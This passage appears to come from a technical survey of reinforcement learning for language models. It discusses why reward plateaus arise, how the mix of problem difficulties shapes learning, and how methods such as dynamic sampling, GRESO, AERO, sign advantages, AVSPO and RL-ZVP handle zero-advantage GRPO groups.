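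Barzilai and colleagues prove that the model learns the correct sequence if, at every step, the right operation has a ratio of at least $1+\alpha$, for some $\alpha>0$, and every wrong one has a ratio below 1. They assume this holds for every version of the model that is at least as likely as the starting one to choose the right operation at each step. The number of updates needed grows roughly as $S^2(1+1/\alpha)$, apart from a logarithmic factor and a dependence on how often the starting model chooses correctly.

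The advantage $\alpha$ can be very small. Suppose the model must find which of $d$ bits determine whether a product is $+1$ or $-1$. If it gets even one bit's role wrong, its answers are right only half the time. When the model starts with random choices, $\alpha=1/2^{d-1}$, or about one in 500,000 for 20 bits. It gets plenty of rewards but learns almost nothing from them about which steps were right. If instead each wrong operation halves the chance of success, $\alpha$ is at least 1 for a sequence of any length.

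A long plateau is still possible when the ratio is favourable, because the theorem counts updates and assumes that the program keeps sampling until it has correct answers. With ten steps and an even chance of choosing correctly at each, a correct answer takes 1,024 attempts on average if any mistake makes the answer wrong. If each mistake only halves the chance of a correct answer, it takes about 18.

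The starting model can also determine which method training converges to. Suppose a model chooses between two operations twice. Choosing operation 1 both times always succeeds, choosing operation 2 both times succeeds on half the problems, and mixing them always fails. If the model chooses operation 1 with probability $p$ each time, its chance of success is $p$ after choosing operation 1 first and $(1-p)/2$ after choosing operation 2 first. Operation 1 therefore has the advantage only if $p>1/3$. Below that, training converges to operation 2 and the average reward levels off at one half, even though the starting model sometimes uses the method that always succeeds.

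The theory assumes that the model can already perform the separate operations. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) tests whether this matters by applying the same reinforcement learning to two models. One had first been trained on two separate skills (using memorised facts and using facts given in the prompt), and the other on problems that combined them. The model trained on separate skills still showed a gain from reinforcement learning at 512 attempts per problem, which the paper interprets as a new ability to combine the skills. The other model's gain had almost disappeared by 32 attempts, so reinforcement learning had mainly made existing solutions more likely. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) similarly argues that a model can learn a task it has never completed if it already has the skills the task requires.

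## How the mix of difficulties produces plateaus, jumps or steady progress

A model that already has the separate skills for a task must still learn to use them in the right sequence, and longer sequences offer more chances to go wrong. Huang and colleagues mathematically analyse training on a mix of tasks that need short and long sequences. They conclude that the differences in length determine whether training progresses steadily or stalls and then jumps.

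### A chain of steps the model already knows

In their task, each problem gives a starting state and $L$ moves, and the model must find the final state. There are $d$ possible states and $d$ possible moves. The order of the moves matters, as with turns of a Rubik's cube, and the theory assumes that applying them in the wrong order almost never leads to the right final state. The model writes down the state after every move, but the reward depends only on the final state.

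The model is a very small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Its feedforward network can already apply any single move to any state almost perfectly. Training changes only the attention layer, which has to pick out the right move from the problem at each step. At first this layer gives every move the same weight, so the feedforward network receives a blend of all the moves and its output is little better than a guess.

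Because the set-up is symmetrical, the state of the attention layer comes down to one number, $q$, which is the score of the right move relative to any other. In a problem of length $L$, the right move gets a share of the attention equal to

$$a_L=\frac{e^q}{e^q+L-1}.$$

With $q=2$, this share is 65% for 5 moves but 14% for 45, because attention is split among more moves in a longer problem. A step becomes reliable once the share exceeds roughly $1/C$, where the constant $C$ describes how strongly the feedforward network responds to the move it receives. The share starts at $1/L$, so it already meets this threshold for problems with up to roughly $C$ moves, and Huang and colleagues prove that training solves them.

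Longer problems start with an almost flat gradient. When $L$ is more than $2C$, the untrained model gets each step right with a probability of at most about $1/\sqrt d$. With 100 states and 20 moves, it would get the whole chain right less than once in $10^{20}$ attempts. It would still reach the right final state about once in 100 attempts, because a series of wrong steps sometimes happens to end there. Almost all its rewards are lucky guesses of this kind, which reveal next to nothing about which move belonged at which step. The expected reward is therefore close to $1/d$, and no component of the gradient is larger than about

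$$\frac{1}{L_{\max}}\,d^{-\Omega(L)},$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the longest possible problem and $\Omega(L)$ stands for a quantity that grows at least in proportion to $L$. If the model instead trains on the correct state after every move, it can learn problems well beyond this limit. The obstacle is therefore the reward, not the network.

Once attention begins to favour the right move, two simple formulas describe each length. Let $\Delta$ be the probability of the correct next state minus that of an unrelated wrong one, which is close to the accuracy per step. Then

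$$\text{reward}\approx\frac1d+\Big(1-\frac1d\Big)\Delta^L,\qquad \text{gradient in } q\;\propto\;\Delta^L(1-\Delta).$$

The factor $\Delta^L$ keeps the gradient tiny until the model can usually complete a whole chain, and the factor $1-\Delta$ shrinks it again once few errors remain. The table leaves out the small contribution of lucky guesses.

| $\Delta$ | Reward, $L=5$ | Reward, $L=45$ | $\Delta^L(1-\Delta)$, $L=5$ | $\Delta^L(1-\Delta)$, $L=45$ |
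|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | practically 0 | 0.016 | practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.9% | 0.059 | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 64% | 0.010 | 0.006 |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 96% | 0.001 | 0.001 |

### Two theorems about mixed lengths

Suppose the training set contains several lengths in equal numbers. The shortest is $C$, and each of the others is $R$ times the one before, up to $L_{\max}$. Huang and colleagues call a length visible when its average reward reaches 0.01 and mastered when it reaches 0.99. $T^{\text{vis}}_k$ and $T^{\text{mas}}_k$ are the steps at which length $k$ reaches these points, and $\eta$ is the learning rate.

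The first theorem covers large gaps, where $R$ grows without limit as the number of states grows. After the model masters one length, the wait until the next becomes visible is

$$T^{\text{vis}}_{k+1}-T^{\text{mas}}_{k}=\tilde\Theta\!\left(\frac{L_{\max}}{\eta}\right)d^{\,C-1}.$$

The symbol $\tilde\Theta$ means that the two sides grow at the same rate, apart from logarithmic factors. The rise that follows takes at most about $L_{\max}L_{k+1}/\eta$ steps. Problem lengths are always smaller than $d$, so when $C$ is large the rise is far shorter than the wait. So each new length has a long plateau near zero and then a steep rise.

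The second theorem covers moderate gaps, where $R$ is a constant of at least 2. The rise has the same limit as before, but the wait is now at most

$$T^{\text{vis}}_{k+1}-T^{\text{mas}}_{k}\le\tilde O\!\left(\frac{L_{\max}}{\eta}\right)d^{\,\frac{RC}{R+C}-1}.$$

With $C=5$, the exponent of $d$ is 0.43 for $R=2$, 0.88 for $R=3$ and 2.33 for $R=10$, and it approaches 4 as $R$ becomes very large. These exponents don't predict how long a plateau will last in a real run. With a thousand states, raising the exponent from 0.88 to 4 would make the plateau more than two billion times as long. The theorems describe how the waits scale as $d$ becomes very large, and the second gives only an upper limit, so plateaus could still be short.

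The theory also predicts the shape of the average reward curve. All problems of the same length depend on the same number $q$, so they improve together. With lengths from 5 to 1,280, $R=2$ gives nine lengths, each worth 11 percentage points of the average, so the curve would look like a fairly steady climb. $R=16$ gives only three lengths (5, 80 and 1,280), each worth 33 points, so the curve would look like a staircase, with a long plateau before each rise.

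### What improves during the plateau

During a plateau, $q$ is still growing. It must rise by about $\ln R$ to go from any length to the next. The gradient comes almost entirely from problems of the length the model has already mastered, where it still makes occasional mistakes. Correcting those mistakes sharpens attention, which slowly makes each step of the longer problems more accurate too. But the mistakes become rarer as attention sharpens, so the gradient shrinks while $q$ still has to rise to reach the next length.

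The size of the gap determines how far it fades. The next length comes within reach when its right move gets a share of about $1/C$ of the attention. At that moment, the right move at the mastered length has a share of about $R/(R+C-1)$. With $C=5$, this is 43% for $R=3$ and 96% for $R=100$. In the first case, the mastered length still produces enough errors to drive learning when the longer one takes over. Huang and colleagues call this a relay. In the second case, errors have almost vanished long before the longer length has any useful gradient of its own, so $q$ creeps upward for most of the wait. (Carried through exactly, this calculation gives $R+C-1$ where the published exponent has $R+C$, a difference that doesn't affect the contrast between small and large gaps.)

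This suggests measuring the error rate on short problems while the average reward is flat. It should keep falling from 1% to 0.1% and below, although a plot of the reward on those problems would appear to have leveled off.

### Experiments with small and large gaps

Huang and colleagues first trained a network much like the one in the theory, with 96 states. When trained only on 5-move problems, it soon solved nearly all of them. When trained only on 15-move or 45-move problems, its reward stayed almost flat. When they mixed all three lengths, so that $R=3$, the network improved on each length in turn, with only short plateaus between them. When they mixed only 5-move and 35-move problems, so that $R=7$, the reward on the longer problems stayed near zero for the whole run.

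The network learned 45-move problems with a stepping stone but not 35-move problems without one, which is strong evidence that the gaps matter. But the $R=7$ run confirms only half of the first theorem, because it shows the plateau and not the jump. The experiment also differs from the theory in that the order of the moves didn't matter, though Huang and colleagues expect this to have little effect at these lengths.

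They then trained two Qwen models with GRPO to multiply pairs of $N$-digit numbers. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, with groups of eight and no KL penalty. The reward was 1 for an exactly correct product, with a penalty for over-long answers. When trained on one number size at a time, the 1.5-billion-parameter model passed 90% accuracy within 100 steps for $N=3$ and $N=4$, but stayed at zero throughout for $N=5$. The 4-billion-parameter model learned to multiply 4-, 5- and 6-digit numbers in separate runs, and improved on sizes from 3 to 9 digits that it hadn't trained on.

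For mixed training, each model had one set of problem sizes with small gaps between them and one with large gaps. Long multiplication of two $N$-digit numbers takes about $N^2$ single-digit products, so comparing $N^2$ across sizes gives a rough idea of how much longer the solutions get from one size to the next.

| Model | Digits in training | Growth in $N^2$ from one size to the next |
|---|---|---|
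| 1.5 billion, small gaps | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1.3 to 1.8 times |
| 1.5 billion, large gaps | 3, 6, 9 | 4 and 2.3 times |
| 4 billion, small gaps | 4, 6, 10 | 2.3 and 2.8 times |
| 4 billion, large gaps | 4, 10, 18 | 6.3 and 3.2 times |

With small gaps between problem sizes, accuracy on each size began to rise quickly soon after accuracy on the size below it had clearly improved, and the model eventually solved some problems of the largest size. With large gaps, accuracy on the next size had a long plateau, and accuracy on the largest size was still zero after 1,000 steps.

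The comparison for the smaller model is especially useful because both of its training sets run from 3 to 9 digits. Nine-digit problems made up a third of the set with large gaps and only a seventh of the set with small gaps, so the model learned more about nine-digit problems from the set that had fewer of them. The table also suggests that no fixed ratio separates smooth from abrupt training, since the larger model's small gaps are about as wide as the second of the smaller model's large gaps.

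The published curves may exaggerate how abrupt each rise was. Huang and colleagues tested 200 problems of each size every 25 steps, always taking the most probable next token. Under this method, a problem's score jumps from 0 to 1 when the correct answer becomes more probable than the leading wrong one, even if its pass rate under random sampling has been growing gradually. Sampling several answers per problem would show whether the pass rate was flat during the plateaus.

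### Lucky guesses and zero-advantage groups

This theory uses the expected gradient over every possible answer, so it has no groups, and its plateaus don't come from zero-advantage groups. The gradient is $p(1-p)(m_+-m_-)$, where $p$ is the probability of a correct answer and $m_+-m_-$ is the contrast between correct and incorrect answers. A problem that mostly produces zero-advantage groups has a tiny $p$. In the theory, $p$ is about $1/d$, which needn't be very small, but the contrast is almost zero because answers that are correct by luck look just like incorrect ones.

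Researchers could use training logs to distinguish the two. With 96 states, luck alone would produce both successes and failures in 8% of groups of eight. GRPO would give a lone success in such a group its usual large advantage, but the update would point in a nearly random direction.

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, study a more extreme case. Their model is given two chains of $n$ points each and must name the end of the chain that contains a given starting point. A guess is right half the time, so 99% of groups of eight would be mixed. If a fixed share of the problems start close to the end of a chain, the model learns the step-by-step method in a time that grows as $n^2$. If every problem starts far from the end, the model's answers barely change for a time that grows exponentially with $n$. The average reward would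 then stay near one half, and filtering out the few zero-advantage groups would not end the plateau.

Multiplication is different because a lucky guess almost never matches a nine- or ten-digit product. The smaller model scored zero on five-digit numbers throughout, so almost every group must have contained only wrong answers, and only the length penalty could have made their rewards differ. These runs therefore support the prediction about gaps, but they don't test the theory's explanation for the flat gradient.

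Finite group size also affects the problem lengths a model has mastered, which supply the gradient during a plateau. Suppose each step includes 128 problems of a mastered length, with a group of eight responses to each problem.

| Failure rate at the mastered length | Mixed groups per step |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 |
| 0.1% | 1.0 |
| 0.01% | 0.1 |

With mean-centred advantages, zero-advantage groups hardly change the expected update, so they add little to the expected wait that the theory predicts. But they make progress depend on a few failures, and small errors by the checker could then produce more noise than signal. If the model fails 0.01% of the time and the checker wrongly rejects 0.1% of correct answers, about ten in eleven mixed groups push the model away from a correct answer.

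In principle, dividing by the standard deviation should help more. With infinitely large groups, it would make the update proportional to the square root of the failure rate instead of the failure rate, and a plateau lasting $d^{C-1}$ would shrink to roughly its square root. But in groups of eight, most of this benefit disappears for lengths the model has mastered, similar to what Bay and Yearick found for the easiest and hardest Big-Math problems.

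The length of a plateau also depends on the optimiser. The theory uses plain gradient steps, which shrink with the gradient. The multiplication runs used Adam, which divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. If gradients were small but free of noise, Adam would scale them up and a plateau of this kind would largely vanish. But gradients estimated from sampled answers are noisy, and Adam scales up the noise too, so neither the theory nor the average gradient alone gives the length of a plateau in a real run.

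### Training at the edge of competence

The relay depends on problems slightly beyond what the model can already do. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested such problems in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They controlled what the model had seen before by training it from scratch, with 100 million parameters, on arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations. Given 128 attempts, the model could then sometimes solve problems with 11 to 14 operations, but almost never those with 15 to 20. The researchers continued training it with GRPO on four separate ranges of operation counts and recorded the reward throughout.

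| Operations in training problems | Reward during GRPO |
|---|---|
| 7 to 10 | Levelled off |
| 9 to 12 | Rose clearly |
| 11 to 14 | Rose clearly |
| 17 to 20 | Levelled off |

The curve for the easiest range is probably flat because the model was already familiar with those problems and had little room to improve, and the curve for the hardest range is probably flat because the model produced too few correct answers to learn from. Training on 11 to 14 operations also improved pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20, which weren't in the training set. A relay depends on this kind of transfer to the next level. But each run used one narrow range, so the experiment doesn't show learning at one level leading to learning at the next within a run, and Zhang and colleagues don't report a sudden jump after a long plateau.

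Prakash and Buvanesh measured curves for mixtures that included a task with no initial success. In their graph-search experiments, a model was unlikely to find a ten-node path by chance, so the barrier on the largest graphs was a run of zero-advantage groups. The reward on the mix of all four graph sizes eventually reached 1.0. Adding only the graphs with five branches of five nodes brought accuracy on the largest graphs to about 85%.

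The two easier sizes that didn't help each had 10 nodes on their branches, compared with 25 for the size that helped and 100 for the target. That ordering fits the theory, but shortcuts the model learned on the smaller graphs also played a part, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested their theory on systems of arithmetic equations. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on three mixtures and measured accuracy on the hardest problems, which had a complexity of 15.

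| Complexity of training problems | Accuracy at complexity 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model did much better on the hardest problems when it trained on easier ones, even if it never saw the hardest during training. Training on very easy problems alone didn't work. Including easy problems still helped substantially when Ran-Milo and colleagues kept the number of difficulty levels, the share of the hardest problems and the training budget the same, so the greater variety of the mixture can't explain the whole gain. The main results are final accuracies, but the training loss levelled off in the run that used only the hardest problems, which suggests that run didn't simply stop too early.

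### Easy, medium and hard subsets

Researchers who split ordinary datasets by difficulty seem to disagree about which part works best for training. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) ranked GSM8K problems by how often the starting model solved them in five attempts, then trained models on different tenths of the dataset for 1,000 steps. The table gives the rise in test accuracy in percentage points and the share of groups that were mixed during training.

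| Subset of GSM8K | Qwen3-4B: mixed groups | Qwen3-4B: rise | Llama-3.1-8B: mixed groups | Llama-3.1-8B: rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 3.7% | 3.5 | 20.9% | 36.5 |
| Medium | 24.5% | 26.7 | 42.0% | 39.4 |
| Hardest | 34.1% | 34.2 | 55.2% | 40.3 |
| Random | 19.0% | 29.5 | 39.3% | 39.4 |

The hardest problems gave the largest gain with both models. Pikus and colleagues attribute this to mixed groups, whose share explains about two thirds of the variation in gains across their runs ($R^2=0.66$). Mixed groups can't fully explain the gains, since the random subset had fewer of them than the medium subset and did at least as well. Some of the gain may also come from answer format, because many simple problems will be counted as hard if the model's answers are often unreadable.

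*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* reports the opposite ranking for MATH. Medium problems helped most, easy ones gave smaller but stable gains, and hard ones helped least. Training on easy and medium problems together beat training on the full dataset. But the paper defines a hard problem as one the starting model failed in all eight attempts, whereas the hardest tenth of GSM8K still produced mixed groups a third of the time. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from different definitions of "hard". Widening the medium set to include problems that took up to eight attempts to solve, instead of at most two, almost always improved results. Both experiments favour difficult problems that the model sometimes solves.

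Pikus and colleagues tracked test accuracy during training and found that training on the hardest subset gave the highest accuracy by step 300 and stayed ahead to the end. The subset comparisons on MATH give only final scores. Neither measured pass rates separately for each difficulty level within a mixed run, so neither can show that learning problems at one level helps with the next.

*Table-r1* (2025) logged rewards and test accuracy while training a model to answer questions about tables by writing programs. A training problem counted as easy if a 7-billion-parameter model's program gave the right answer, medium if the program ran but gave a wrong answer, and hard if it failed to run. The reward for correct answers was already much lower on the medium set than on the easy one. Training on a random mixture of all three sets reached 76.5% accuracy, training on the easy and medium sets together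 reached 75.5%, and training on any single set did worse. Repetition could explain part of that difference, because each run drew 44,000 problems, which meant about 6 passes through the easy set but 19 through the much smaller hard set.

A developer can also raise the difficulty during training. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, repeatedly measured the model's success on GSM8K problems and trained only on those in a chosen difficulty band. Staying with medium problems gave a test accuracy of 64.5%. Moving through five successively harder bands gave 65.9% at the fourth but only 64.1% at the fifth. These are averages over three runs, and the differences are small. The fifth band also came last, so longer training could explain some of the fall.

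Li and colleagues also followed 1,495 problems through a training run and report that many alternated between getting easier and getting harder. They measured each pass rate with 32 rollouts and ignored changes smaller than 12.5 percentage points. That threshold is too low to rule out chance. A problem with a constant pass rate of 50% would show a change at least that large between two tests more than a third of the time. Some problems probably did get harder, but the count of reversals overstates how many.

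There is other evidence that progress on hard problems can reduce accuracy on easy ones. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) finds that most of the rise in reward comes from easier problems. Training on hard problems increased pass@k, so the model could solve a wider range of problems, but long training also reduced average accuracy on MATH-500 as the model forgot easy ones. This can't happen in Huang and colleagues' theory, because a higher $q$ helps at every length, but real problems of different difficulty may need different skills.

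The mix of difficulties also depends on the model and the maximum answer length, not just the dataset. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) compares two OpenAI models on 15,470 problems. For 32.3% of the problems, switching models changed whether all, some or none of the attempts succeeded. For one of the models, raising the maximum answer length from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens cut the share of hard problems from 33.1% to 10.6%. A longer limit could therefore close a gap between difficulty levels without adding problems.

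Training also changes the mix of difficulties. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) sorted its training problems again after each of several rounds. The share that the model failed in all 256 attempts shrank each round, as some of these problems moved into groups that could earn a reward. Some would have moved by luck on retesting, but luck can also move problems the other way, so luck alone wouldn't steadily shrink the unsolved share. Counts taken between rounds can't show whether the problems became solvable gradually or in a burst. To find out, a researcher would have to keep the easiest and hardest problems the same, vary only the levels in between, and sample every level often enough to see its pass rate rise from well below 1%.

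## What happens when zero-advantage groups are avoided or given a signal

If zero-advantage groups cause the long flat stretch in average reward, removing them or giving them a signal should shorten it. Several training methods do one or the other. Researchers mostly built these methods to save computation or raise benchmark scores, so their results are only indirect evidence about plateaus. A higher final score can come from faster progress on problems the model already solved half the time. Measuring how long the reward stays flat, or how many rollouts a problem takes to produce its first correct answer, would give more direct evidence.

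### Filtering after sampling

The best-known filter is dynamic sampling, from *DAPO*. The program samples a group of answers to each problem and discards every group whose answers are all right or all wrong. It draws more problems until it has a full batch of mixed groups, then updates the weights.

Dynamic sampling can shorten a plateau on a plot without reducing the number of rollouts the model needs to learn. If every problem in the DELTA run had a pass rate of 0.1%, the 450-step plateau would have yielded about 343 mixed groups. Dynamic sampling needs 48 mixed groups per update, so the rollouts from those 450 steps would be enough for only seven updates. Each update would be about 63 times as large because it averages over mixed groups alone. With plain gradient steps, the total change in the weights would be the same. The plateau would shrink from 450 steps to seven but use as many rollouts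 as before.

An optimiser such as AdamW partly rescales small gradients, so many weak updates may move the model further than a few strong ones. In *No Prompt Left Behind*, Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on *DAPO*'s mathematics problems. At first the model solved only about 2% of the problems in a batch, so dynamic sampling needed about 50 times the usual number of rollouts per update. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

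| Training | Rollouts | Updates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 541,000 | 1,056 | 49.9% |
| Dynamic sampling, limited rollouts | 827,000 | 32 | 35.1% |
| Dynamic sampling, equal updates | 2,859,000 | 1,056 | 49.6% |

The filtered run was far behind GRPO even with about 1.5 times as many rollouts. It only matched GRPO when given the same number of updates, which took more than five times as much sampling. Filtering did somewhat better with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, where it raised average accuracy from 31.1% to 32.9% with the same number of updates and about 2.5 times as many rollouts.

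*DAPO* reports a larger benefit. Dynamic sampling was the last of five changes to the training recipe, and adding it raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition from 42% to 50%, a difference of 2.4 problems out of 30. A separate plot shows a filtered run reaching the same accuracy as an unfiltered one in fewer steps. The paper reports that the filtered run also took less time, because the longest answers in a batch largely determine how long sampling takes. But the paper describes the reward in most of its runs as rising steadily, so the comparison tests whether filtering speeds up training in general, not whether it helps a run escape a plateau.

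*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling with groups of eight did not improve task accuracy. The paper's explanation is that filtering can remove all the correct answers and leave only inferior ones to compare. The null result is more useful than this explanation, which doesn't fit *DAPO*'s procedure of keeping or discarding whole groups.

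### Predicting which problems to skip

Dynamic sampling generates answers that it then discards. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Act Only When It Pays*, tried to avoid generating them. Their method, GRESO, counts how many zero-advantage groups in a row a problem has produced. If the count is $z$, the program samples the problem at its next turn with probability $p_e^{\,z}$. With $p_e=0.5$, a problem with three such groups in a row has a one-in-eight chance of being sampled.

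GRESO keeps separate values of $p_e$ for all-correct and all-wrong problems. It adjusts them during training so that about 25% of the sampled groups have zero advantage, with twice as many all-wrong groups as all-correct ones.

The method assumes that uninformative problems tend to stay uninformative. When Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, more than 90% of the problems with a zero-advantage group in one pass through the data also had one in an earlier pass. Of the problems that ever had one, about 20% later produced mixed groups. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because late in training about 80% of all groups had zero advantage. At that rate, 96% of problems would have at least one zero-advantage group in any two passes even if the passes were independent.

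The predictions still worked. Late in the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of the groups that GRESO sampled were mixed, compared with about 20% for dynamic sampling. On one dataset, the 7-billion-parameter model reached its best checkpoint after 6.3 million rollouts with GRESO, compared with 13.1 million with dynamic sampling. Training for 1,000 steps took 88 hours instead of 178, and average accuracy was 57.5% instead of 57.8%.

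So GRESO saves computation, but it doesn't help the model solve a problem for the first time, because every failed visit to a problem makes the next visit less likely. Adjusting $p_e$ limits this effect. In the run that Zheng and colleagues examined, $p_e$ for hard problems fell at first and then rose as the model improved.

### Larger and adaptive groups

Increasing the group size makes zero-advantage groups rarer without discarding anything. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, varied the group size from two to eight on mathematics problems of medium difficulty. Final accuracy rose from 51% with groups of two to 58.7% with groups of three. As the group size increased from three to eight, the share of zero-advantage groups in the first 100 steps fell from 34% to 15%, but accuracy stayed between 57% and 60%, even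 though the larger groups also used more rollouts. Harder problems might give a different result.

A program can also give some problems larger groups than others. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that dynamic sampling with a fixed group size discards most hard problems, so training favours problems of medium difficulty. It proposes drawing more samples for hard problems so that they yield a signal too.

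Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Train Less, Learn More*, built a method of this kind called AERO. It first samples eight answers per problem. If all eight are wrong, it samples two more at a time until one is correct or the batch has used its budget of 16 answers per problem. If it finds a correct answer, it keeps one correct and one incorrect answer for the update.

This moves rollouts from easy problems to hard ones. If a third of the problems are still unsolved after eight attempts, each can have up to 24 more. A problem with a 1% pass rate then has a 27% chance of at least one success, compared with 15% for a fixed group of 16. But on a plateau where the model fails nearly every problem, there are no easy problems to take rollouts from, so the benefit disappears.

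With AERO, the share of all-wrong problems fell from 33.6% to 26.1% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 24.4% to 17.8% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Part of this fall is automatic, since unsolved problems get more attempts. The smaller model's reward curve closely matched the one from GRPO. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 34.5% with AERO and 34.0% with GRPO for the smaller model (p = 0.28), and 48.0% and 46.9% for the larger (p = 0.05). The gain was clearer on programming problems, where accuracy was 26.4% with AERO and 23.8% with GRPO. The more definite benefit was that AERO halved the computation per step, mostly because the updates used fewer answers.

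### A fixed reference instead of the group mean

Another approach keeps the zero-advantage groups and changes the advantage. Nie and colleagues replaced the group mean with a fixed reference, using the "sign" advantage

$$A_i = 2r_i - 1.$$

Every correct answer gets +1 and every incorrect one gets −1, regardless of the other answers in its group. When every sampled answer in a group is wrong, the update makes them all less likely, and the probability they lose goes to other answers, some of which may be correct.

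Nie and colleagues prove that this helps on average. The expected contribution of all-wrong groups to the update is

$$(1-p)^{G-1}\,\nabla_\theta p,$$

which points in the direction that raises the pass rate. For any single group, though, the push is mostly noise. When correct answers are rare, most of the probability taken from the sampled answers goes to other wrong ones.

In the one-parameter model from earlier, the useful part is weak. At a pass rate of 0.1%, a failure moves the log-odds by only 0.001 units and a success by about 1, so a thousand failures push about as far as one success. Counting every group, the expected sign update is $2\nabla_\theta p$. The pass rate of a hard problem therefore still grows in proportion to $p^2$, so learning still starts slowly. If the pass rate is exactly zero, the expected update is also zero.

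In Nie and colleagues' 200-step GSM8K runs with groups of four answers, test accuracy averaged 73.8% with sign advantages and 28.4% with group-relative advantages. They call the group-relative baseline DrGRPO, but it divided advantages by the standard deviation, as GRPO does. An intermediate version gave each answer in an all-wrong group an advantage of −1/4 instead of −1, and its accuracy was 45.9%.

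Nie and colleagues also describe the training curves for one run with sign advantages and one with the baseline. Reward rose from 0.21 to 0.76 with sign advantages, and the share of all-wrong groups fell from 70% to 10%, while reward in the baseline run stayed between about 0.25 and 0.40. This is the most direct evidence from any of these methods that giving all-wrong groups a signal can turn a nearly flat curve into a rising one.

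But the missing signal alone doesn't easily explain the size of the gap. With groups of four, the expected sign update on hard problems is only about a third larger than the baseline's. A modest difference in speed could still produce a large gap if one run's reward rose sharply just before step 200 and the other's would have done so later.

The accuracy measure also exaggerates the gap between the baseline and the sign method. The untrained model scored 25.5% when it always chose the most probable next token, but 81.4% in a separate test on 200 questions, with random sampling and answers of up to 512 tokens. The low score is therefore probably due more to unreadable or cut-off answers than to an inability to solve the problems. In the separate test, the baseline scored 85.3% and the sign method 93.2%, a gap of 8 points instead of 45.

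The gap was also much smaller with groups of eight, where the baseline reached 81.7% and sign advantages reached 85.8% over five runs. Those runs also limited training answers to 192 tokens instead of 256, so group size may not explain all of the baseline's recovery. On MATH-500, the baseline models scored higher, at 32.3% compared with 29.3% for sign advantages over three runs.

The most relevant result for plateaus comes from the weakest model, a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model that scored 17.4% both before and after training with sign advantages. Nie and colleagues attribute this to a lack of correct answers on most problems. If they are right, penalising failures didn't make up for the missing successes, at least within 200 steps.

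### Virtual rewards

*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* proposes adding made-up rewards to zero-advantage groups. The method, called AVSPO, works as follows:

1. The program measures the share of zero-advantage groups in the batch and compares it with a threshold that changes during training.
2. If the share is above the threshold, the program adds between one and $G$ virtual rewards to each zero-advantage group. In an all-wrong group these are small positive numbers, at most 0.1. In an all-correct group they lie below 1.
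3. It recomputes the mean and standard deviation with the virtual rewards included, then uses them to calculate advantages for the real answers.

A virtual reward has no text attached, so it gives the model no better answer to imitate. If eight wrong answers get one virtual reward of 0.1, the new mean is 0.011 and the standard deviation is 0.031, which gives every real answer an advantage of −0.35. With eight virtual rewards, the advantage is −0.81. AVSPO is therefore close to the sign method with a variable strength. It pushes the model away from all its wrong answers equally, regardless of how close each was to being right.

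Across six Qwen models, AVSPO cut the share of zero-advantage groups from 28–45% to 11–18%, a relative reduction of 58–63%. The definition of a zero-advantage group counts only real rewards. If the published figures also counted virtual rewards, adding those rewards would automatically produce much of the drop.

AVSPO raised average accuracy by about 4 to 6 points over GRPO. But in this study, GRPO often damaged abilities that the models already had. One 14-billion-parameter model scored 89.2% on GSM8K before training, 71.8% after GRPO and 77.4% after AVSPO. Some of the average gain over GRPO therefore came from AVSPO doing less damage, not from improving on the original models.

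In the study's one measurement of speed, the full method took 295 steps to reach 60% on MATH-500 with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, while versions with a fixed threshold took 350 to 420. GRPO finished at 58.6%, so it has no comparable figure. A model on its way to 60% accuracy may never have been on a plateau, so these step counts may not show how quickly the method escapes one.

### Signals from individual tokens

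Le and colleagues also proposed a way to learn from zero-advantage groups, which they call RL-ZVP. It leaves mixed groups as they are. In the other groups, each token gets its own advantage, based on the entropy $H_t$ of the model's next-token probabilities at that point:

$$A_t=\begin{cases}\alpha H_t & \text{if all answers are correct,}\\ -\alpha\,(H_{\max}-H_t) & \text{if all answers are wrong.}\end{cases}$$

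Here $H_{\max}$ is the highest entropy in the answer and $\alpha$ is usually 0.1. In a correct answer, the most uncertain tokens get the largest reward, because they often determine the next step. In a wrong answer, they get the smallest penalty, so that the model keeps trying different approaches. But NAPO gives the largest penalty to wrong answers with a lot of early uncertainty, so researchers don't agree on how to use entropy here.

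RL-ZVP raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 2.8 points over GRPO for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and by 5.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, with no extra rollouts. The researchers then removed parts of the method for the smaller model to see which mattered. The table gives averages over three benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.8% |
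| Signal from all-wrong groups only | 47.3% |
| Signal from all-correct groups only | 47.8% |
| Signal from both | 49.9% |
| Signal from both, but a flat +1 or −1 | 46.9% |

Learning from all-wrong groups alone added about half a point, which could be chance. The flat version, which treats zero-advantage groups as the sign method does, gained almost nothing. This conflicts with the 45-point gap for groups of four, but less so with the 4-point gap for groups of eight, the size Le and colleagues used for this model. The flat version also made the advantages much larger for most tokens, which may have hurt performance. With $\alpha=0.3$, RL-ZVP itself did worse than GRPO.

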